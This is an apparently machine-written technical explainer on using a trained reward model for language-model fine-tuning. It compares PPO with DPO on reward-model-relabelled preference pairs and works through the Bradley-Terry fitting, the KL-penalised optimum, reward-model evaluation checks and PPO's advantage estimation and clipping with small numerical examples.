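# After the Reward Model: PPO Fine-Tuning Compared with DPO on AI-Relabelled Data

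## The two ways to use a trained reward model

Developers train a large language model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a model that can continue almost any passage, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers trains it to respond to requests. A third stage, preference training, uses judgements about which of two responses is better, since people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use those judgements to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

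A developer with a trained reward model can use it in two ways to fine-tune a language model. Both start with a supervised fine-tuned model and a set of prompts, and both keep the reward model frozen. In the first, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the scores to adjust the language model. In the second, the developer uses the reward model to label the better response in each of many pairs, then trains the language model on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reinforcement-learning loop.

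The policy, π, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, and is used to keep the policy from drifting too far from it. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

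### From comparisons to scores

Human judges say which response is better, not by how much. To turn such verdicts into scores, developers assume a model of how choices arise, and the usual one is a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score r and sets the chance that one response beats another at

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

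where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that the better response wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded verdicts most likely. For each preference pair, the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 when the network scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual construction, in which the network starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The pairs often come from longer rankings. In OpenAI's version of the procedure, surveyed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath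 and colleagues, 2024), labellers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best policy either. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The formula also assumes that people's preferences place all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent a group of judges who on average favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

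### The shared objective and its optimum

Training the policy on reward alone would push it towards whatever response scores highest, including text unlike anything on which the reward model learned to judge. Both methods therefore start from an objective with a penalty in it:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), with responses y drawn from π.

The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the policy moves away from it. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the responses by preventing the policy from collapsing onto a single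 high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so each response contributes r − β log(π/π₀). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β, and r/β can move inside the logarithm, which becomes log(π / [π₀ exp(r/β)]). The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

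π∗(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The remaining quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π∗) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π∗. The probability of each response under π∗ is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

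Suppose that a prompt has only four possible responses, and let β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.314 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 2.009 | 0.427 |

The fourth column sums to 4.702, which is Z, and dividing by it gives the last column. Response D goes from the least likely response to the most likely, but the other three together still have more than half of the probability under the optimal policy. Average reward rises from 1.0 to 2.08 at a KL divergence of 0.54, so the objective is 1.55. A policy that always answered D would have a reward of 3 and a KL divergence of 2.30, so its objective would be 0.70, which is lower than the 1.0 the reference model gets without further training.

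The result depends heavily on β. At β = 10 the optimum barely moves from the reference model (0.36, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.12), while at β = 0.1 response D takes more than 99.9% of the probability. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) interpret β as reflecting how far the developer trusts the reward model, with a small β if the model is accurate and robust and a larger one if not. A β of 1 makes the arithmetic easy but is not typical. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) settled on 0.05 for PPO with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, though such values are hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. At any β, a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, because its new probability is a multiple of the old one.

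### Two routes to the same target

With only four possible responses, the table already gives π∗, so no training algorithm is needed. A real prompt has far too many possible responses to compute Z(x), and even if we knew π∗, we would still have to get a neural network to sample from it. PPO and DPO are two ways to train a network to approximate π∗ without computing Z(x).

In PPO, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty from the score. An update then makes the tokens of that response more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse, with a limit on how far one update can move the policy. In the example, the policy starts at the reference model and at first writes D about once in ten attempts. Each time, the high score raises D's probability, so D appears more often in later batches.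 The reward model has to stay loaded until the last step because it scores responses that the policy writes during training.

DPO rearranges the formula for π∗ to give the reward in terms of the policy. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, that reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus β log Z(x). The second term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. In the example, the log-ratio is 1.45 for D and 0.45 for C, and the difference of 1 equals their difference in reward. Rafailov and colleagues put these log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the scores, which yields a classification loss on preference pairs that trains the policy directly. The policy generates no responses during this training. If a reward model supplied the labels, it did so beforehand, and the developer can unload it.

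PPO is the older of the two. John Schulman and colleagues published it in 2017 as a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, the same year that Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a reward learned from human comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues trace the pipeline for language models to work by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, and OpenAI's work on summarisation and instruction following then made it standard. DPO followed in 2023 as a reaction to the pipeline's complexity, and in November 2025 *When Data is the Algorithm* described it as the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, the survey by Wang and colleagues describes newer work that uses no learned reward model and often trains with GRPO, a relative of PPO with no separate value network. The choice between PPO and DPO on a reward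 model's labels matters most for tasks where a program can't check the answer.

### Whose labels DPO trains on

DPO can train on pairs labelled by a reward model, because its loss only requires that one response in each pair be marked "chosen", whatever the source of the label. Rafailov and colleagues used machine labels in the first experiment of their 2023 paper introducing DPO, where a sentiment classifier decided which of two film-review continuations was preferred. Using DPO with a reward model may still sound contradictory, because they presented it as a way to learn from preferences without fitting a separate reward model, and much of the later literature describes it that way. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), for instance, calls PPO "reward-based" and DPO "reward-free".

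DPO was designed to remove the reward model, but there are reasons to bring it back. Human labels cover a fixed collection of responses, whereas a reward model can score any response to any prompt, including responses the current model has only just produced. Liu and colleagues also argue that judging between two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one, so a separate network trained only to judge may learn more from the same human data than a policy that has to learn both at once. This argument is plausible, but it depends on the reward model being right about responses that no human has compared.

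Once a reward model exists, DPO can train on any of three datasets.

- Original labels: the pairs as human or other annotators first marked them. The reward model plays no part, though developers may have trained it on the same pairs.
- Old responses, relabelled: the texts stay as they were, and the reward model decides which one is chosen.
- New responses, sampled and labelled: a model, often the supervised fine-tuned one, writes fresh responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model marks the pairs.

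In the four-response example, suppose an old dataset contains the pair B and C, and the annotator picked B. If the scores in the table are the true ones, that happens in about 27% of such comparisons. Training on the original label pushes the policy towards B. Relabelling reverses the pair, since C scores 2 and B scores 1, but it can't teach the policy about D if D is not in the dataset. Sampling new responses can add D, since two independent draws from the reference model include it at least once 19% of the time. Labelling new responses also takes little work, because scoring all four once settles all six possible pairs. Human comparisons do not scale like that, which is why *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as a problem of spending a limited labelling budget. Its approach is to generate a large pool of candidates for each prompt and have only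 the most informative pairs labelled.

Liu and colleagues compared the original labels with two kinds of new data, in which a reward model labelled the pairs. They sampled responses from the supervised fine-tuned model for the first kind and used rejection sampling to imitate draws from π∗ for the second. In the four-response example, rejection sampling would mean drawing from the reference model and keeping A with probability 0.05, B with 0.14, C with 0.37 and D always. The responses kept would then occur in the proportions shown in the table's last column.

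On a dialogue task, responses from a 770-million-parameter policy trained with the DPO loss beat the dataset's reference answers 36% of the time after training on the original labels, and 59% after training on either fresh samples or rejection-sampled pairs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human data as the labelling model, so it may share some of that model's errors. Results from human raters were more mixed. Asked to pick the best of three summaries on a Reddit summarisation task, they chose the model trained on original labels 21% of the time, the one trained on fresh samples 10%, and the one trained on rejection-sampled pairs 48%. The effect of relabelling alone can't be isolated in this experiment, because the new datasets differed from the original in their prompts and responses as well as their labels.

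*When Data is the Algorithm* is a more recent example of using rewards to score old responses. It scored the pairs in existing open DPO datasets with preference rewards and selected a smaller mixture, UltraMix, from them. Models trained on UltraMix did better across a range of benchmarks than models trained on larger individual datasets. Here too, the gain has more than one cause, since the scores were used to select pairs as well as to assess their labels.

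Most published comparisons of PPO and DPO train DPO on the original preference labels. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO directly on each preference dataset and PPO against a reward model fitted to the same dataset, so only PPO used the reward model. This is a fair test of two complete pipelines that start from the same labelled pairs, but a poor guide for a developer who already has a reward model and could use it with either method. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites this study, among others, for the conclusion that well-tuned PPO can outperform DPO, and that conclusion has the same limitation. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), which studies how a preference for lists and bold type spreads from reward models to policies, is a closer match because it used the same reward models both in DPO training and as the reward in online PPO.

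## Testing the reward model before using it

A reward model can be good enough to relabel a dataset and still work poorly for PPO. Relabelling uses only which response in each pair scores higher, while PPO uses the scores themselves, on new responses that the policy generates during training.

Suppose a reward model gives the four responses in the earlier example scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3. All six pairs are still in the right order, so the relabelled dataset is the same and DPO produces the same policy. But with PPO at β = 1, the optimal probability of D rises only from 0.1 to 0.102, whereas with the true scores it would rise to 0.427. Multiplying every score by 100 fixes this case, but it doesn't fix a reward model whose scores vary widely across responses the policy never generates and hardly at all across the ones it does.

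### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The easiest check is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score on labelled pairs held out of its training. A reward model won't reach 100% on human labels, because annotators sometimes pick the worse response. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The best reward model they tested agreed with about 67% of the votes.

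If the held-out pairs resemble the pairs that need labels, accuracy is most of what matters for relabelling. Frick and colleagues tested this on newly sampled responses. Nine popular reward models each scored the same 128,000 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and a response of random rank became the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train a separate policy on each reward model's dataset, then ranked the policies with 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted that ranking better than any other metric they tried. The correlation reached 0.80 when they used a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories instead of its average accuracy.

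Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the same ranking. All nine reward models had scored well on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores can distort a correlation. Still, four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the Llama model they started from, though the differences were within the margin of error, so relabelling with a well-regarded reward model can fail to improve the policy.

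A reward model's accuracy predicts less about the results of PPO. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench in which most questions have one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. They also ran PPO on one 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about equal quality, as long as they suited the policy in ways described below.

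*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar weakness in generative reward models, which write out a rationale with their verdict. Verdict accuracy predicted RLHF results poorly, while a score that also checked the rationale reached a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark. A model that reaches a correct verdict for a bad reason still gives a correct label, but there is less reason to expect it to judge a new kind of response correctly.

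### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Held-out pairs usually come from other models, so for the second check the developer samples pairs from the policy about to be trained, gets trusted labels for them, and measures accuracy again.

The two figures can conflict. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy. A separate reward model supplied the labels and served as the gold judge, whose scores are treated as the truth.

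| Share of training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on older responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who wants to relabel the older responses should use the model in the last row, and one who wants to label fresh samples should use the model in the first. Razin and colleagues used the scores for reinforcement learning with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute. They found that reward models with high accuracy on old responses but low accuracy on the policy's own responses worked poorly for training, and that using them tended to raise the score without improving quality.

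Malik and colleagues found that PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different line of models than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. This happened even with some of the top scorers on their benchmark. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and train it on their own base model, not to download the finished one. Ivison and colleagues had already seen the choice of prompts affect results. With training prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 70-billion-parameter reward models raised one policy's score on that test from 46% to as much as 62%, while their weakest reward model did worse on any prompts other than the kind it had been trained on. The sample for this check should therefore use the prompts planned for training.

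Some ordering errors have little effect on PPO. Suppose response B is better than response A, but the reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.2. Both scores are below the starting policy's average of 0.96, so PPO makes both responses less likely. If a relabelled dataset contains A and B as a pair, the same mistake produces a wrong label, and DPO pushes the policy towards A.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines a "harm-aware" accuracy, which ignores wrong orderings when every dispreferred response scores below the policy's average. It also proves, for a simplified policy, that some errors speed up training. If the policy often writes a mediocre response and rarely an excellent one, scoring the mediocre response accurately can raise its probability so much that training stalls. Scoring it too low avoids this. In tests with 13 reward models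 and four small policies, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain from RLOO better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so ranking accuracy alone is not a good enough basis for choosing a reward model for PPO.

### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and an independent test grades the picks. The method requires no training. In the four-response example, a single draw is D 10% of the time, but 16 draws include D 81% of the time, so a perfect reward model would pick D that often. This check is stricter than pairwise accuracy because one badly overrated response among the 16 can spoil the pick.

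Frick and colleagues plotted the quality of the responses that reward models picked from N candidates, as N grew to 32. On a set of programming problems, quality rose and then fell for many reward models, because more candidates gave them more chances to pick a response they overrated. Such a curve is a serious warning before a PPO run, since PPO will search through far more than 32 responses. It also matters for relabelling if the developer takes the top scorer among several new responses as the chosen one, but it matters less if the pairs consist of old responses.

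A good benchmark score is stronger evidence that a reward model will work for relabelling than for PPO. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance, but the score was only a rough guide to PPO performance. Razin and colleagues offer a reason: a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but it is not guaranteed to be optimal for reinforcement learning.

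In 2024 Ivison and colleagues ran both kinds of test on four reward models, then used each model to train a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO. They trained two of the reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic preferences, and two on a larger mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | PPO, all tests | PPO, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
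| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The policy averaged 56.8 before PPO, and all four reward models improved it. The mixture raised the 13B model's RewardBench score by nearly 19 points but lowered the average of the policy trained with it by 0.6. The 70B UltraFeedback model raised the average by only 0.6, mostly through mathematics. Best-of-16 correctly ranked that model first, but it ranked the 13B UltraFeedback model last, even though the policy trained with that model came second. Four reward models and differences of about a point are too little to show which test is better, but they do show that a large gain on a reward-model test may not produce a better policy after PPO.

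Newer benchmarks have only partly closed this gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks for personalised preferences.

### The spread of scores within a prompt

Reward variance is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses. In the example, it is 1.0 with the true scores and 0.0001 with the compressed ones. Doubling every score quadruples it, so developers have to put reward models on a common scale before comparing their reward variance.

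Razin and colleagues show why low reward variance slows reinforcement learning. Each update weights a response by how far its score is from the average, so if all the likely responses score about the same, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. They prove that, as the variance falls, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum time ten times longer.

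To test this, they squeezed the gold judge's scores together without changing their order, which gave a reward model with perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. The five learned models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630, and all of them raised the true reward faster than the artificial model did. After one pass through the prompts, variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated with it at 0.94. Accuracy on old responses correlated at −0.51, partly because of the artificial model. The learned models' advantage was temporary, because over longer training the true reward levelled off sooner with them and could fall.

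A wide spread of scores doesn't help if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true reward. No single reward model was best for all the policies, which is another reason to test a reward model with the policy it will train. The spread should also reflect differences in quality. One part of *RewardBench 2* tests this with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks that the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

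A narrow spread of reward scores doesn't harm relabelling as long as the order is right. Near-ties are a problem because tiny errors can decide the label, and standard DPO gives that label the same weight as any other. A developer can drop these pairs, but choosing pairs with the widest possible gap doesn't always improve results. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compared two ways of building pairs from six responses scored by a reward model. In several cases, DPO did better with two random responses than with the best and the worst.

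### Sensitivity to length and formatting

The last check is whether the score depends on a response's appearance. The developer can correlate score with length across responses to the same prompt, or rescore a response after changing only its format, say from a paragraph to a list.

Benchmark accuracy can miss this weakness. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model rose during reinforcement learning largely because responses got longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. A higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to a better policy, and the reward model's susceptibility to this kind of exploitation mattered more.

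PPO is more exposed to length bias because the policy can keep writing longer responses as long as they score higher. DPO trains on a relabelled dataset with a fixed range of lengths and formats. The developer can also measure the bias before training by comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, and then rebalance the pairs.

### When the reward model fails on the policy's responses

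A reward model that does well on old pairs but badly on the policy's own responses needs different data, and more of the same kind may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why. A network that can't represent human preferences perfectly fits them best on responses like those in its training pairs. Even with unlimited pairs from the supervised fine-tuned model, it would learn the best fit for that model's responses, which generally differs from the best fit for the responses the policy writes later. For the same reason, a good test result before PPO starts applies only to the starting policy.

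The direct remedy is to sample pairs from the current policy, have people or a stronger judge label them, and retrain. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrained the reward model without new labels, giving more weight to the old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For each response, they divided the current policy's probability by the original model's, then multiplied the two ratios to get the pair's weight. If the policy in the example had reached its optimum, the pair C and D would have a weight of 6.7 and the pair A and B a weight of 0.12.

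On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, two rounds of retraining raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, according to a gold judge. Reweighting probably explains only part of the gain. To keep the weights stable, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which brings nearly all of them close to 1. They also updated the reference model each round, so the KL penalty kept the policy close to its latest version. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports faster training and better generalisation when the reward model adapts to the policy's current responses throughout PPO.

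If the mismatch lies in the base model or the prompts, replacing the reward model, as Malik and colleagues suggest, is the safer choice. But a reward model that fails on fresh samples may still rank the old responses well enough to relabel them, and a developer who labels fresh samples in several rounds can repeat the check before each round. During PPO the policy changes with every update, so the checks have to continue throughout the run. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and looking for responses with unusually high rewards that independent checks don't support.

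## Fine-tuning with PPO inside the reinforcement-learning loop

A PPO run repeats the cycle of sampling, scoring and updating, sometimes thousands of times, so small errors in how the code turns scores into updates can build up.

### The four models

Four networks take part, and training changes two of them.

| Model | During training | Output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | changes | a probability for each possible next token | writes the responses |
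| Reference model | frozen | the same, for the tokens the policy wrote | supplies the KL penalty |
| Reward model | frozen | one score for a finished response | says how good the response is |
| Value model | changes | the reward to expect from this point on | says what score would be normal |

The value model, or critic, provides a baseline for judging a response's score. A score of 3 is good if the policy averages 1 on that prompt, but bad if it averages 5. The value model reads the prompt and the response so far, and predicts the reward still to come. PPO then reinforces the policy's choices when the reward exceeds the prediction. After training, the developer keeps the policy and can discard the value model.

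### From one score to a reward for each token

Each iteration starts by sampling responses from the policy. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, collected 512 responses at a time, each up to 256 tokens long on dialogue tasks. The code stores the policy's probability for each token it generated. The reward model then gives each finished response a single score, r(x, y), and the reference model computes its own probability for each token.

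The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the code can charge the KL penalty token by token. Let y_t be the token at position t, s_t the prompt plus everything written before that token, T the last position, and π_old the policy that wrote the batch. The reward at position t is

r_t = −β log[π_old(y_t | s_t) / π₀(y_t | s_t)], with r(x, y) added when t = T.

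If the policy gives a token probability 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the reward for that token includes a penalty of 0.69β. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the reward includes a small bonus instead. Over the whole response, these rewards add up to r(x, y) minus β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, and the average of that sum is the shared objective.

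The score arrives only at the last token, so the code has to work out which tokens deserve credit for it. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) does this with the value model's predictions, written V. It first measures how much each token changed the outlook:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where V after the last token is zero. The advantage of a token is then a weighted sum of its own δ and all later ones:

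Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but language-model training usually uses γ = 1, so rewards are not discounted. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the value model.

Suppose response D in the four-response example is three tokens long and still has its final score of 3. The policy has not yet moved from the reference model, so the penalty is zero. The value model predicts 1.0 before the first token, 1.4 before the second and 2.5 before the third.

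| Token | Prediction before it | δ | Advantage, λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.90 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.58 | 1.1 |
| Third | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

With λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made just before that token. This estimate is right on average even when the value model is wrong, but it is noisy because the first token gets credit for everything that came later. With λ = 0, most of the credit goes to the second token, which raised the predicted reward most, but any error in the predictions directly affects the update.

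The right choice of λ depends on response length. At λ = 0.99, the final score reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.08 if the response has 256 tokens, and about 0.00004 if it has a thousand. In a long response, the training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the value model's estimates. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) sets λ to 1 − 1/(αL) for a response of L tokens, a rule taken from earlier work on long reasoning. This keeps the weight near exp(−1/α) at any length, which is about 0.08 with the paper's α of 0.4.

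### The clipped update, worked through

The code now has an advantage for every token and can update the policy. Let ρ_t = π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t), the probability of the token under the policy as it is being updated, divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t),

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. The constant ε is often 0.2.

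We can follow one step by treating each of the four responses as a single token. The average reward under the reference model is 1, so a well-trained value model predicts 1 for this prompt, and the advantages are −1 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and 2 for D. A typical batch of 100 responses contains 40 As, 30 Bs, 20 Cs and 10 Ds. C and D contribute equally to the first update because D has twice the advantage but is half as common.

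Suppose an update raises D's probability from 0.10 to 0.13. The ratio is 1.3, and the objective takes the smaller of 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The value stays at 2.4 however much further D's probability rises, so raising it past 0.12 doesn't improve the objective for this sample. For A, clipping limits decreases instead. Once A's probability has fallen from 0.40 to 0.32, a ratio of 0.8, lowering it further brings no improvement. If an update raised A's probability by mistake, say to a ratio of 1.25, the objective would be −1.25, not the clipped −1.2, so optimizing it would still lower A's probability.

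Clipping removes the incentive to push D's probability further, but it doesn't set a hard limit, because updates on other samples can still change that probability through shared parameters. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1. It starts to matter when the code splits a batch into minibatches and updates after each one. Xu and colleagues used four minibatches.

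At β = 1 the optimal probability of D is 0.427. If each batch raises D's probability by no more than a fifth, the policy needs at least eight batches to reach the optimum. The penalty grows as the probability rises. When the probability reaches 0.20, the penalty is log 2, and D's reward after the penalty is 2.31. At the optimum, all four responses have the same reward after the penalty, 1.55. The value model's correct prediction is also 1.55, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

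The code also updates the value model on the same batch, minimising the squared difference between V(s_t) and a target. With λ = 1, the target is the reward the response went on to receive, while a smaller λ mixes in the value model's own earlier predictions. Qi and colleagues found that a value model trained on these mixed targets soon appeared to explain nearly all the variation in them while the policy's training was still unstable. They advise λ = 1 for the value model's targets, whatever λ the policy uses. Explained variance is still useful for monitoring if the code computes it against actual rewards, as one minus the ratio of the prediction error's variance to the rewards' variance.

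They also criticise PPO's clipping. A fixed limit on the probability ratio lets A's probability move by 0.08 but D's by only 0.02, and a token that starts at 0.9 can never reach the upper limit. In a test on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, training reward under PPO rose and then collapsed. It stayed stable when they limited the change in probability instead of the ratio.

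### The ablations of 2024 and what came after

PPO has a reputation for being hard to tune. To find which settings matter, Xu and colleagues started from a plain version with a batch size of 64 and added three techniques one after another. The first was advantage normalisation, which subtracts the batch mean from each advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The second was a larger batch size of 512. The third was to update the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the policy's weights.

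The dialogue task, HH-RLHF, uses human comparisons of assistant responses. A separate reward model, not used in training, serves as the gold judge. APPS and CodeContest are sets of programming problems, and their reward comes from test cases. The table gives the judge's score for dialogue and the percentage of problems solved for code, with five attempts per problem on APPS and a thousand on CodeContest.

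| | HH-RLHF | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

Without the three techniques, PPO made the model worse on code; with them, it made the model better. Plain PPO already delivered about 94% of the total gain on dialogue. Dialogue was the only task here with a learned reward model, and it shows little need for any of the three, although developers often cite these ablations as a guide to PPO for preference training.

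Later studies have not settled the question for learned reward models either, because they mostly used rewards from checkable answers. *Magistral* (2025), one such study of a reasoning model trained with GRPO, reports that performance did not depend strongly on batch size but got worse with more than two minibatches per batch. It found no significant difference between normalising advantages within a minibatch, normalising them within the responses to one prompt, and not normalising them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that batch size and normalisation may interact because the average and standard deviation of a small minibatch are noisy.

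Qi and colleagues go further and recommend leaving normalisation out. As the policy nears its optimum, the advantages and the updates should shrink towards zero, but dividing by an ever smaller standard deviation amplifies the remaining advantages, which are mostly noise. With the compressed reward model from the previous section, whose scores were a hundredth of the true ones, normalisation multiplies the tiny advantages by 100, so the policy starts learning at full speed. But normalisation does not change the optimal probability of D, which is still 0.102 at β = 1, so a single update that took D to the clipping limit of 0.12 would overshoot it.

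In their larger experiments, removing normalisation brought only a modest gain. Their rewards also fell in a known range, usually 0 to 1, whereas the scale of a learned reward model is an arbitrary result of its training. Normalisation means the learning rate doesn't have to be adjusted to that scale. It seems a sensible default for PPO with a learned reward model, as long as the developer watches for advantages that have become mostly noise late in the run.

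### The penalty, the scale of the scores and the reference model

Doubling every reward score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a developer can't set either the reward scale or β without knowing the other. Xu and colleagues tried four values of β on the dialogue task. The judge's score was 0.705 with no penalty, 0.720 at β = 0.05, 0.718 at 0.1 and 0.629 at 0.2. Raising β to 0.2 therefore lost about half of the gain from PPO, while removing the penalty lowered the score only slightly. However, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation data, and this early stopping probably made up for some of the missing penalty.

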